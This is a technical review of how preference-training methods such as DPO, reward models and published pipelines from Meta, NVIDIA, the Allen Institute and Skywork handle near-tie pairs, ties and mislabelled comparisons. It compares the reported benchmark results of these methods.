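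| Training data | DPO, Kendall's τ | Listwise DPO, Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Original rankings | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every ranking | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| Lower response moved to the top in 40% of rankings | 0.302 | 0.321 |
| Lower response moved to the top in every ranking | 0.039 | 0.103 |

Swapping the closest neighbours in every ranking did modest damage, while putting the wrong response at the top of every ranking left the models little better than chance. The second error also reverses more labels on average, so these results alone don't show that errors on close calls are almost harmless. Four responses make six pairs, and swapping two neighbours reverses one of them. Moving a response to the top reverses two on average, if it is equally likely to come from any lower position.

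By that count, swapping the closest neighbours in every ranking reverses about 17% of the pairs, and promoting a response in 40% of rankings reverses about 13%. The listwise model scored almost the same with either error, 0.322 and 0.321, as did a smaller model, 0.244 and 0.243. So near-tie errors did about as much harm as errors at the top when roughly equal numbers of pairs were reversed. The near-tie errors were also systematic, because the slightly worse response always won, whereas random mistakes would partly cancel out.

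The models may have become worse at judging close calls even though the overall damage was modest. For the listwise model, swapping the closest neighbours lowered the share of pairs in the right order from about 68% to 66%. That share counts all six pairs equally, so the loss could have fallen mainly on the closest pair. The protected version's gains on these data are so small that they are weak evidence of a benefit. With 40% of the closest neighbours swapped, for example, it raised the small model's τ from 0.268 to 0.274. The paper reports two scores for one setting on clean data, 0.284 and 0.261, which differ by several times as much.

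Flips can also depend on features of the response, such as its length. Luo and colleagues simulated flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the learned and true weights, which shows whether the model weights features in the right proportions, regardless of how strong its preferences are overall. With lopsided feature distributions, DPO's angle grew from 16 degrees at a flip rate of 10% to 58 degrees at 40%. RW-DPO reduced it to 14 degrees at 10% but did no better than DPO at 40%. When flips were purely random and features were symmetric, the robust methods barely improved the angle and mainly corrected the strength of the preferences.

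FA-DPO, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2026, addresses such errors by using each pair's features to estimate the chance that its label was flipped. Luo and colleagues note that its theoretical guarantee holds only if the assumed relationship between features and flips is correct. A developer would have to know which features mislead annotators, and the labels alone may not reveal that.

### What the judges measure

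Most of these language-model results rely on reward models as judges, which are trained on preference labels and so can share the biases that the robust losses are supposed to remove. Cho and colleagues rechecked some of their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on unflipped data, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. On the same 80 Vicuna prompts, both methods improved on DPO by much less under Claude than under the reward model. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO fell from 77% to 61%, and ROPO's fell from 72% to 55%.

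Sometimes the judges disagree about which method is better. In Kim and colleagues' noise-free UltraFeedback test, the mildest version of DPO-PRO beat DPO by 32.6% to 29.8% when the reward model judged, but lost by 43.2% to 43.8% when GPT-4o-mini did. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found that their reward-model judge agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 69% of the time on 512 prompts.

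Win rates also measure how well a model writes, which can differ from how well it ranks other people's answers. In Luo and colleagues' runs, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO predicted unflipped test labels less accurately than DPO at every flip rate. At a 30% flip rate, both were right about 61% of the time, compared with 65% for DPO and 67% for cDPO, even though cDPO had the lowest win rate. RW-DPO's accuracy fell from 65% to 61% as the flip rate rose from zero to 30%, while its win rate held steady. A steady win rate is therefore weak evidence that a model still makes fine distinctions.

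Chittepu and colleagues found a similar trade-off without planting any errors. They told the model which of two preferences was stronger and required a larger margin for the stronger one. One version of their training data represented every preference equally, while the other included strong preferences more often. The model trained on the first version chose correctly on 80% of test pairs, compared with 71% for DPO, mainly because it got more close calls right. Its answers beat those from DPO 58% of the time. The model trained on the second version was no more accurate than DPO, but its answers won 62% of the time. They suspect that the first model overfitted to noisy weak preferences.

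## Experiments that drop, keep or re-use close calls

Researchers testing how to handle close calls in natural datasets measure closeness by a model's loss, an AI judge's ratings, or the votes of several reward models. They then drop the close pairs, keep them, or train on them with a different loss. Their results conflict, partly because these measures pick out different pairs.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

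Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that training on pairs that are too difficult for a given model makes it worse, even when the labels are correct. They first checked that difficulty is stable across training runs. In 40 runs with four models, they recorded when the model learned each of 300 held-out pairs, counting a pair as learned once its margin stayed above 0.4. Pairs learned late in one run tended to be learned late in the others.

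Tracking every pair at every step takes a lot of compute, so they used validation loss instead. They split the dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half, and computed the DPO loss on the pairs in the other. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the three losses for each pair. The average had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the order in which models learned the pairs.

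Their method, Selective DPO, drops the pairs with the highest validation loss and trains on the rest from easiest to hardest. The table shows the results of dropping half of UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks use an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO |
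|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |

The gains of 9 to 16 points are in the raw win rate. Controlling for length reduces them to 12 points for Mistral and 7 for Llama, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They also took the DPO scores from an earlier paper but tuned Selective DPO's learning rate themselves, so tuning may account for part of the difference.

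In a separate experiment that avoids the tuning problem, Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for plain DPO and reused it to train on the easy pairs alone. As judged by a reward model, the easy pairs still gave better results with all four models on both datasets, and including the difficult pairs lowered the result by 9.4 points on UltraFeedback. Sorting the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

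### Difficult pairs, close pairs and wrong labels

A pair can be difficult for a model without being a close call. In one pair that Gao and colleagues place near the limit of Mistral's ability, the task is to add 62,944,725 to a 15-digit number. The preferred answer is correct and the rejected one is wildly wrong, so anyone with a calculator would choose the same response. The reward gap is large, but a small model can't detect it. The differences in GPT-4's ratings of the two responses also overlapped heavily across easy, medium and difficult pairs.

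To test whether the difficult labels were simply wrong, Gao and colleagues took Argilla-7k, a curated dataset of about 7,000 pairs, and flipped the labels on the hardest 40%. Mistral's performance dropped as it had before. This rules out that most of those labels were wrong, but not that many were. If 30% had been wrong, flipping every label in that group would have left 70% wrong. Gao and colleagues describe two of the three hardest pairs as mislabelled. In one, the task was to punctuate a sentence. The rejected response did only that, while the preferred one also added an unrequested description of the Pacific coast.

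Flipping had worked in an earlier experiment. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH dataset, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's, averaged the result across the ten models and called it the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label.

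They then asked GPT-4 to label pairs from the validation set. Its choices matched the original labels on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. They also divided the training data into ten equal groups by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each.

| Training group, from lowest preference strength | Accuracy of the new reward model |
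|---|---|
| Bottom 20% | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | About the same as guessing |
| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than guessing |

Reversing the labels on the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength produced better reward models. Training on only the most obvious choices, the top 10%, did not work best, because the model quickly reduced its loss to almost zero by learning superficial patterns.

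The results of the two flipping experiments are compatible. GPT-4 disagreed with 84% of the labels at the bottom of Wang and colleagues' ranking, so reversing them probably corrected far more labels than it made wrong. The hardest 40% of a curated dataset is a much broader group, and most of its labels can be right.

A reward model trained on pairs with preference strengths near zero learned almost nothing useful. This is weaker evidence for dropping near-ties than it seems, because the way Wang and colleagues selected the pairs partly explains it. In each pair, the features that the ten models had learned to reward roughly cancelled out. The pairs could still contain a finer distinction that all ten models had missed, and a tenth of the dataset might be too little to learn it from. GPT-4's agreement of 54% is also about two standard errors above chance, which is consistent with labels that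 are right slightly more often than wrong.

### Larger models can use harder pairs

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes on Argilla-7k, adding pairs from easiest to hardest, and estimated the share of the data at which each model's win rate peaked. That share was larger for larger models.

| Model size | Best share of pairs to train on |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
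| 7 billion parameters | 71% |
| 14 billion parameters | 81% |

They conclude that larger models can learn from differences that smaller ones can't. If so, some of the pairs that are effectively noise for a small model contain fine distinctions that a larger model could use, and a filter designed for the small model would discard them. Difficulty also depends partly on the model. A 7-billion-parameter model improved less with a ranking made by a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own.

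If the trend continued, each doubling in size would add about eight percentage points, and a model of 70 to 80 billion parameters would do best when trained on every pair, but three sizes from one model family can't show that it would. The estimates come from fitting a parabola to ten runs per size, so they depend partly on that assumed shape. All the runs also used the same small, curated dataset and the same reward model as the judge.

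The trend may also level off. A larger model can learn to add long numbers, but it can't make a flipped label correct or learn which of two bakery names is better from a random choice between them. In a dataset with many flipped labels, the mislabeled pairs would be among the hardest even for a perfect model. Much larger models probably need less filtering for difficulty, but these results don't show that they can do without filtering for label errors.

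### Training on the preferred response alone

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, measured closeness by the rating gap, the difference between an AI judge's scores for the two responses. They divided UltraFeedback into three bands by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each set with DPO. The narrower the gaps in the training set, the worse the model performed.

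Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO only where the rating gap is at least 0.5. On the other 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which makes a given response more probable without comparing it with another:

loss = −log σ(m) if the rating gap is at least 0.5

loss = −(1/T) · log π(W) if it is smaller

T is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the preferred response W. Training starts with the widest gaps and ends with the fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and also trained models with Selective DPO.

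| Model and benchmark | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 16.8% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 4.7% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 5.1% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

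MixDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both models but did worse on Arena-Hard with Llama. Selective DPO did much worse than in its original tests. It nearly doubled Llama's raw win rate, but the gain disappeared once the benchmark controlled for length. With an instruction-tuned version of Llama, Selective DPO won only 1.1% of comparisons, against 20.3% for DPO. A gap that large suggests unsuitable training settings, but it also shows that the original gains don't carry over automatically.

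Pang and colleagues isolated the effect of the close pairs by giving three models the same DPO training on the pairs with wider gaps. One model then continued with DPO on the close pairs, one stopped, and one switched to fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than the one that stopped, and about the same raw win rate.

This doesn't show that the comparisons were useful, because the fine-tuning loss doesn't use the rejected response. The comparison only determines which response the model imitates, and even that choice may be arbitrary. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest difference between scores. If so, the two responses in each pair below the threshold have equal scores, and the "preferred" one wasn't rated higher. Fine-tuning a model on the rejected responses from the same pairs would test whether the choice mattered. If that worked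 equally well, the gain would have come from imitating reasonable answers.

Pang and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that fine-tuning counteracts DPO's tendency to make answers too long. This would explain why the gain appears mainly in the length-controlled score. If so, fine-tuning on other text of ordinary length might work just as well. Fine-tuning on UltraFeedback is no substitute for DPO, however. When they fine-tuned Llama on all the preferred responses without DPO, its win rate fell from 10.2% to 1.7%.

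The comparisons seem to matter more once the rating gap reaches half a point. The table shows the results as Pang and colleagues raised the threshold, which moved more pairs from DPO to fine-tuning.

| Pairs fine-tuned instead of compared | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap below 0.5 | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| Gap below 1 | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| Gap below 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.8% |

With the highest threshold, about half the dataset goes to fine-tuning, and the model does worse than plain DPO on both measures. This may be because pairs with small but real gaps contain useful comparisons that fine-tuning doesn't use, or because a long fine-tuning stage undoes what the model learned from DPO.

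In a further test, they still fine-tuned on a tenth of the data, but this time on the next-closest tenth of pairs, and trained on the closest tenth with DPO. The win rate fell from 36.7% to 30.3% and the length-controlled rate from 14.4% to 8.7%. The amount of fine-tuning can't explain the drop, so this supports treating the very closest pairs differently.

DPO on exact ties alone did little good. Pang and colleagues trained models on 2,000 pairs of responses with identical scores, either both good or both poor. Llama's win rate fell from 10.2% to between 6% and 8%, while Mistral's rose from 1.2% to about 2%.

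### When both responses become less likely

DPO can do harm when two responses are very similar, even if the label is right, which is another reason to discount such pairs. The model margin compares only the two responses, so it can rise while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, an effect called likelihood displacement.

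Suppose a model can answer a dangerous request with a polite refusal, a firm refusal or compliance. For simplicity, suppose training can change only r, the strength of the model's tendency to refuse. The replies have scores of r, 1.2r and −r respectively, and the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of its score. The annotator prefers the polite refusal to the firm one, and the label records this correctly.

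| r | Polite refusal | Firm refusal | Compliance | Margin, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 52% | 6% | 0 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.2 |
| −1 | 11% | 9% | 80% | 0.4 |

The refusals differ only in firmness, so training can favour the polite one only by lowering r. The margin grows at every step and the DPO loss falls, so training appears to be going well, but the model has gone from usually refusing to usually complying.

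A real model has far more parameters and could learn politeness separately from refusal. The danger is greatest when the model represents the two responses almost identically, because the difference between them may then be an incidental feature that also appears in very different replies. More accurate labels wouldn't prevent this effect. Razin, Malladi and colleagues found in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that it could weaken models' refusals.

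Similar responses can have a large reward gap, as "366" and "364" do for a question about leap years, while two very different poems may have a gap of zero. Pang and colleagues compared rating gaps with the distance between the responses' embeddings, numerical representations of their meaning. Pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to be farther apart, which they found counter-intuitive, and they suspected the embedding model. But if the measurement is right, likelihood displacement is a weak explanation for DPO's poor results on small rating gaps. Their training curves don't settle the matter, because loss, accuracy and margin can all improve while both responses become less likely.

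Filtering for similarity didn't help in their tests either. They used a score that Razin and colleagues had designed to find pairs prone to displacement. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 16.8% with DPO on all the data, 13.9% when they kept 90% of it, and 11.9% when they kept half. But AlpacaEval 2 measures general helpfulness, so these results don't show whether the filter would protect refusals.

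Developers can also change the loss and keep the pairs. DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin if the preferred response becomes less likely than it was before training:

loss = −log σ( m − β · λ · max(0, log(π₀(W) / π(W))) )

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. In the refusal example, lowering r from 1 to −1 makes the polite refusal about a quarter as likely. With λ = 1, the penalty would be about 1.4, far more than the 0.4 gain in the margin, so the loss would rise. In Pang and colleagues' tests, DPOP and two other remedies nevertheless had raw win rates of 4% to 8%, below the model's 10.2% before preference training. Poor settings may partly explain these results.

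### Training on labelled ties

Leaving ties out of training can have drawbacks, as Chen and colleagues found when they tested their Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO. They trained translation models with and without ties, examined the margins on new pairs, and tested whether the Rao–Kupper rule could use those margins to sort the pairs into wins and ties. The results are for β = 0.1.

| Training | Average margin on clear pairs | Spread of margins on ties | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified |
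|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, ties added as wins | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao–Kupper, ties labelled | 2.9 | 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The model trained without ties was almost certain which translation was better in a typical tied pair, with a margin of 13, although the two were almost equal in quality. Its margins on tied pairs averaged close to zero only because large preferences in both directions cancelled out. A model trained without close calls therefore still develops preferences about them, because it extends whatever it learned from clear pairs.

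Adding ties as ordinary wins reduced this overconfidence but lowered translation quality. Labelling them as ties reduced the overconfidence further, without that loss in quality. Models trained on labelled ties also stayed closer to the starting model than those trained on clear pairs alone.

Tie training has a drawback for anyone interested in fine distinctions. The tie loss pushes the margin towards zero even though one translation in each tied pair had a slightly higher quality score. The model learns that the translations are close but not which is better.

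In the final version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report no harm, and also report improvements over ordinary DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to their conference slides, these tests defined ties differently. In translation, a tie was a pair that different automatic metrics ranked in opposite orders, which resembles diverging preferences more than a near-tie. In mathematics, they sampled eight solutions to each problem and, when all eight were correct, recorded two of them as a tie. Training on that label teaches the model to treat different correct solutions alike. The label is much more reliable than a judgement that two essays are equally good, so the gain may not extend to ordinary close calls.

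*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also used the Rao–Kupper approach, with a threshold α of 0.5. Its training sets had 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs each, and responses with equal quality scores counted as ties. The table shows results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scored conversations out of ten.

| Share of ties | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
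| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO's best result with Mistral came without any ties. Its lead over DPO was also largest there, at 0.28, and shrank to 0.10 as the share of ties grew, so the ties can't explain the advantage. Part of it probably comes from the threshold, which makes the model favour a clear winner by a wider margin. With Llama, the best result came with 20% ties, but the scores follow no steady pattern.

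The training set stayed the same size, so every tie replaced a clear pair. The experiment therefore tests whether a tie is more useful for training than a clear preference, which is a demanding standard. A developer who already has both would instead want to know whether adding the ties helps.

Ties that people declared gave somewhat better results. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between anonymous models. Including ties as 17% of the data raised TODO's accuracy on clear test pairs from 76.8% to 78.5% and its MT-Bench score from 5.52 to 5.83. DPO's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3%, although its MT-Bench score also rose. These differences are small, but a person's judgment that two answers are equal may be more informative than matching scores from an AI judge.

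### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from measuring closeness in different ways. A strict enough Selective DPO filter would drop the long addition problem, because a small model can't do the sum. MixDPO would normally train on the same pair with DPO, because a competent judge would give the right and wrong answers very different ratings. These treatments could be reversed for two bakery names, because the rating gap would be close to zero, but validation loss could be low if the model had learned a habit, such as favouring shorter names, that happened to match the label. Selective DPO's success is therefore evidence about pairs that a model can't learn, and only indirectly about pairs that people can barely distinguish. Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between validation loss and rating gap, but Gao and colleagues found the gap a poor guide to difficulty,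 so it's unclear how much the two kinds of pairs overlap.

The training loss matters as well. Chen and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both tested dropping the closest pairs and training on them with plain DPO, and both found that plain DPO did badly. Chen and colleagues kept the pairs without the damage by using tie training, and Pang and colleagues did so by fine-tuning, but neither compared these two methods. Fine-tuning may be the better use of a close pair if both responses are good, and tie training may be better if the model has an unjustified preference between them.

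Results also depend on the benchmark. Selective DPO did worse than DPO on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with every model Gao and colleagues tested.

| Model | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Gao and colleagues say Mistral's score dropped so much because the filter had removed many mathematical pairs and because the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the automatic scorer rejected. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. In Pang and colleagues' tests, MixDPO left Mistral at 38.5%, the same as before preference training, while DPO lowered it to 30.5% and Selective DPO to 28.5%. The AlpacaEval 2 scores alone would not have shown the loss in mathematics.

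## What published training pipelines do with close calls

Most leading developers don't publish the details of how they choose preference pairs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *HelpSteer2* that most of the well-known models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, came without detailed information about their preference data. The evidence therefore comes mainly from developers whose models anyone can download. Many of them drop close calls or give them less weight, but few have published a test of whether that helps.

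### Meta's move from margins to filtering

*Llama 2* (2023), a technical report from Meta, describes how annotators chose between two responses and marked the winner as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained its reward model on all four groups, but asked for a wider score difference where the preference was stronger. If d is the winner's score minus the loser's, then

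loss = −log σ(d − margin)

weight = σ(margin − d)

Meta tried two sets of margins. The large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest label to the weakest, and the small ones were a third as large. When training begins and d is near 0, the large margins give the four groups weights of 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The closest calls therefore keep their ordinary Bradley–Terry weight, while the clearest pairs get almost twice as much.

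The table shows how often the reward model agreed with annotators about which response was more helpful.

| Label | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margin helped a little, mostly on clear pairs. Meta's researchers concluded that the larger margin made the model worse on similar responses, but their evidence is a drop of 0.7 points, which could be chance. The margin was meant to teach degrees of preference, but they found that it pushed scores towards two extremes, and warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

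If people split 55–45 on a pair, even a model that always predicts the majority's choice will match a single person's label only 55% of the time. The model may therefore have learned something from the closest pairs, even though its accuracy on them is only about 55%. Meta's researchers argued that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chatbot, but these figures can't confirm that.

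Close calls also became more common as the chatbot improved, because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses. Over 14 batches of labels, the share marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply. A developer who drops close calls will therefore lose a growing share of the labels as the models get better.

A year after Llama 2, Meta began dropping close calls. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators again rated preferences on four levels of strength, but Meta trained its reward model and DPO models only on the top two. It also removed the margin term from the reward model's loss, because the improvement had diminished as the dataset grew. A margin based on preference strength is also less useful when only two levels remain. The passage that states the filtering rule doesn't compare it with keeping the weaker preferences. The paper describes the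 filter as following Llama 2, but the Llama 2 report describes training the helpfulness reward model on all of Meta's helpfulness data.

Meta kept one source of fine distinctions. Annotators sometimes edited the winning response to improve it, and Meta trained the reward model to rank the edited version above the original. Even if an edit is slight, we can be much more certain which version is better than we can with two similar samples, because the annotator was trying to improve the response. Meta also added a term to DPO to guard against likelihood displacement.

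Lambert reports that using the strength of preference in training hasn't become standard among developers.

### How NVIDIA treats disagreement and ties

NVIDIA has published its rules in more detail. For its HelpSteer2 dataset, at least three annotators scored each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and two more scored it if the first scores differed by more than 2 points. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most. They then dropped both responses to a prompt if the remaining scores for either one still differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the data. They acknowledged that such differences can reflect individual preferences as well as misunderstandings, and chose the threshold as a compromise.

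NVIDIA trained its HelpSteer2 reward models to predict each response's scores. This doesn't require a winner, so two responses that everyone scores 3 can stay in the data.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA asked annotators to compare the same responses directly, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so that annotators would look closely at small differences. The researchers again kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where these still spanned more than 2 points, and rounded the average for each remaining pair. They then dropped a further 22% because the average rounded to zero, which they took as a sign of low confidence.

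Those 22% were 2–1 votes rather than ties, apart from a few pairs with fewer than three labels. When three labels span no more than 2 points, their average rounds to zero only if two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. If annotators choose independently and 60% of people prefer response A, a 2–1 vote favors A 60% of the time, as often as a single label does. NVIDIA discarded these pairs as too uncertain, but a dataset with one label per pair would have included them without any sign of doubt.

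Keeping the three most similar labels can also hide real disagreement. If five annotators answer −3, −3, 2, 2 and 2, the rule keeps the three 2s and the labels look unanimous.

Wang and colleagues tested the 10% rule. Their best reward model at that stage scored 93.7 on RewardBench, which measures how often a model ranks the better of two responses higher. Putting the widely disputed pairs back lowered the score to 92.7, and using every annotation lowered it to 92.3. On the part of the benchmark that compares good chat responses with great ones, the score fell from 85.7 to 84.2 and then 82.2. Removing disagreement therefore seems to have helped the model make fine distinctions. But every pair in the benchmark has one accepted answer, so the test couldn't detect the loss of a legitimate minority view. Their ablations also don't cover excluding pairs that averaged zero.

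They also tested a way of down-weighting slight preferences. Their scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the stated strength, s, from 1 to 3:

loss = −s · log σ(d)

A "slightly better" pair has a third of the influence of a "much better" one when the model's scores are the same. The researchers expected this to reduce the effect of mistakes, which they thought were more common on slight preferences.

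| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from a model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With Llama 2's margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss gained about a point on RewardBench but had no clear benefit in DPO. Models trained with the ordinary, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, where the margin of error was almost 3 points.

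In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same exclusion rules to a larger collection that had more than 40,000 pairs after filtering. They released the pairs whose ratings averaged zero but didn't train their reward models on them. Such pairs were especially common in the multilingual part of the data, while labels in the other parts clustered around a clear preference. One explanation they suggest is that the multilingual annotators came from a different company and hedged more. A filter based on stated preference strength can therefore remove pairs because of how annotators express themselves, and in this dataset it would remove a larger share of the non-English data than of the rest.

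### Pairing the best response with the worst

Developers who use a model as the judge can avoid most close calls before they choose a training loss. They sample several responses to each prompt, score them, and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest.

If the rewards of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 52% of random pairs have a reward gap below 1. The share falls to about 11% if a developer samples four responses and pairs the best with the worst, and to 0.3% with eight responses. These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge's errors vary as much as the true rewards, the expected true gap is only half the gap in scores, because errors tend to raise the top score and lower the bottom one.

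The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes score thresholds for pairing the best response with the worst. For helpfulness, the best response had to score above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. For safety, on a scale from 1 to 5, it had to score above 3 and at least 1 point higher, so a 5 could be paired with a 4. The developers also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit length bias. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a looser rule that removes best-against-worst pairs only if the scores are equal or the lengths differ by more than 100 words.

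People sometimes prefer one of two responses that have the same score. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses in HelpSteer2 had equal helpfulness scores, annotators who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Those scores came from humans, so the figure may differ for an AI judge, but a rule that drops pairs with equal scores probably discards some that people can tell apart.

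*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a method that doesn't need a judge. To train its reasoning models, the institute took each preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and each rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's responses alone made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7. This shows that pairs with a wide gap can help, but not that close pairs would have hurt.

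*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), on which the Olmo method is based, tests this more directly. It built 21 datasets from models of different strengths and found that the average quality gap between paired responses strongly predicted how much training helped, and that the best gains required some minimum gap. This is evidence against using a dataset of mostly close calls, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should remove the close calls from a mixed dataset.

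A wide gap isn't always enough either. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained an average of 3.2 points from a preference dataset designed for a small OLMo 2 model. It gained only 0.2 points from pairs produced by Qwen models of the same sizes that Olmo 3 used. One possible reason is that when the winner always comes from one model and the loser from another, training can reward the first model's habits as well as its quality.

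Olmo 3's later reinforcement learning also drops ties, removing any group of responses that all earned the same reward. This loses no training signal, because the method learns only from differences in reward within a group.

### Keeping the difficult pairs

Some developers seek out more of the pairs their reward models get wrong or are unsure about. *Skywork-Reward-V2* checked its reward model against human-verified labels. For each verified pair the model got wrong, the pipeline retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a large unverified pool. If the model gave the correct response a probability of 60%, the pipeline retrieved up to four, and at 90% only one. AI judges then relabelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide.

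The quality of the new labels mattered a lot. In a test of one round, data that AI judges had filtered without human examples raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while data that humans had filtered raised it by 2.3. A separate test varied how much help the human annotators had.

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
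| Also notes on what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

Some of the gain may come from pairs with the hidden differences Xing describes, which a search can reveal. But the test covered a mixture of pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from apparent close calls.

The Skywork team also reversed the labels on pairs it had discarded because people or models judged the rejected response better. Adding these reversed pairs raised its best reward model's average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This supports Cho and colleagues' objection to filtering.

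For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA instead created difficult pairs whose labels it could trust. It paired good responses from a weaker model with bad ones from a stronger model, since the pairs would otherwise be too easy for the reward model. One way to get a bad response was to give the stronger model a slightly different prompt. If a user asks for a vegan lasagne recipe, the stronger model might be asked for a vegetarian one and write a polished recipe with cheese. That recipe is a much worse answer to the user's request, but a reward model that relies on polish will miss the difference.

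Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses a reward model to compare every pair of responses sampled for a prompt during reinforcement learning. Eight responses give 28 comparisons, including the best against the second-best, whereas pairing only the best with the worst would give one.

### Which choices developers have tested

The published tests mostly concern disagreement, preference strength and wrong labels. The rules that remove near-ties have much less support.

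| Choice | Published support |
|---|---|
| Wider margins for stronger preferences, *Llama 2* | Ablation, gain of about 0.5 points |
| Dropping widely disputed pairs, Wang and colleagues | Ablation, gain of 1 point |
| Scaling the loss by strength, Wang and colleagues | Comparison, gain of 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Reversing discarded labels, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Comparison, gain of 2.8 points |
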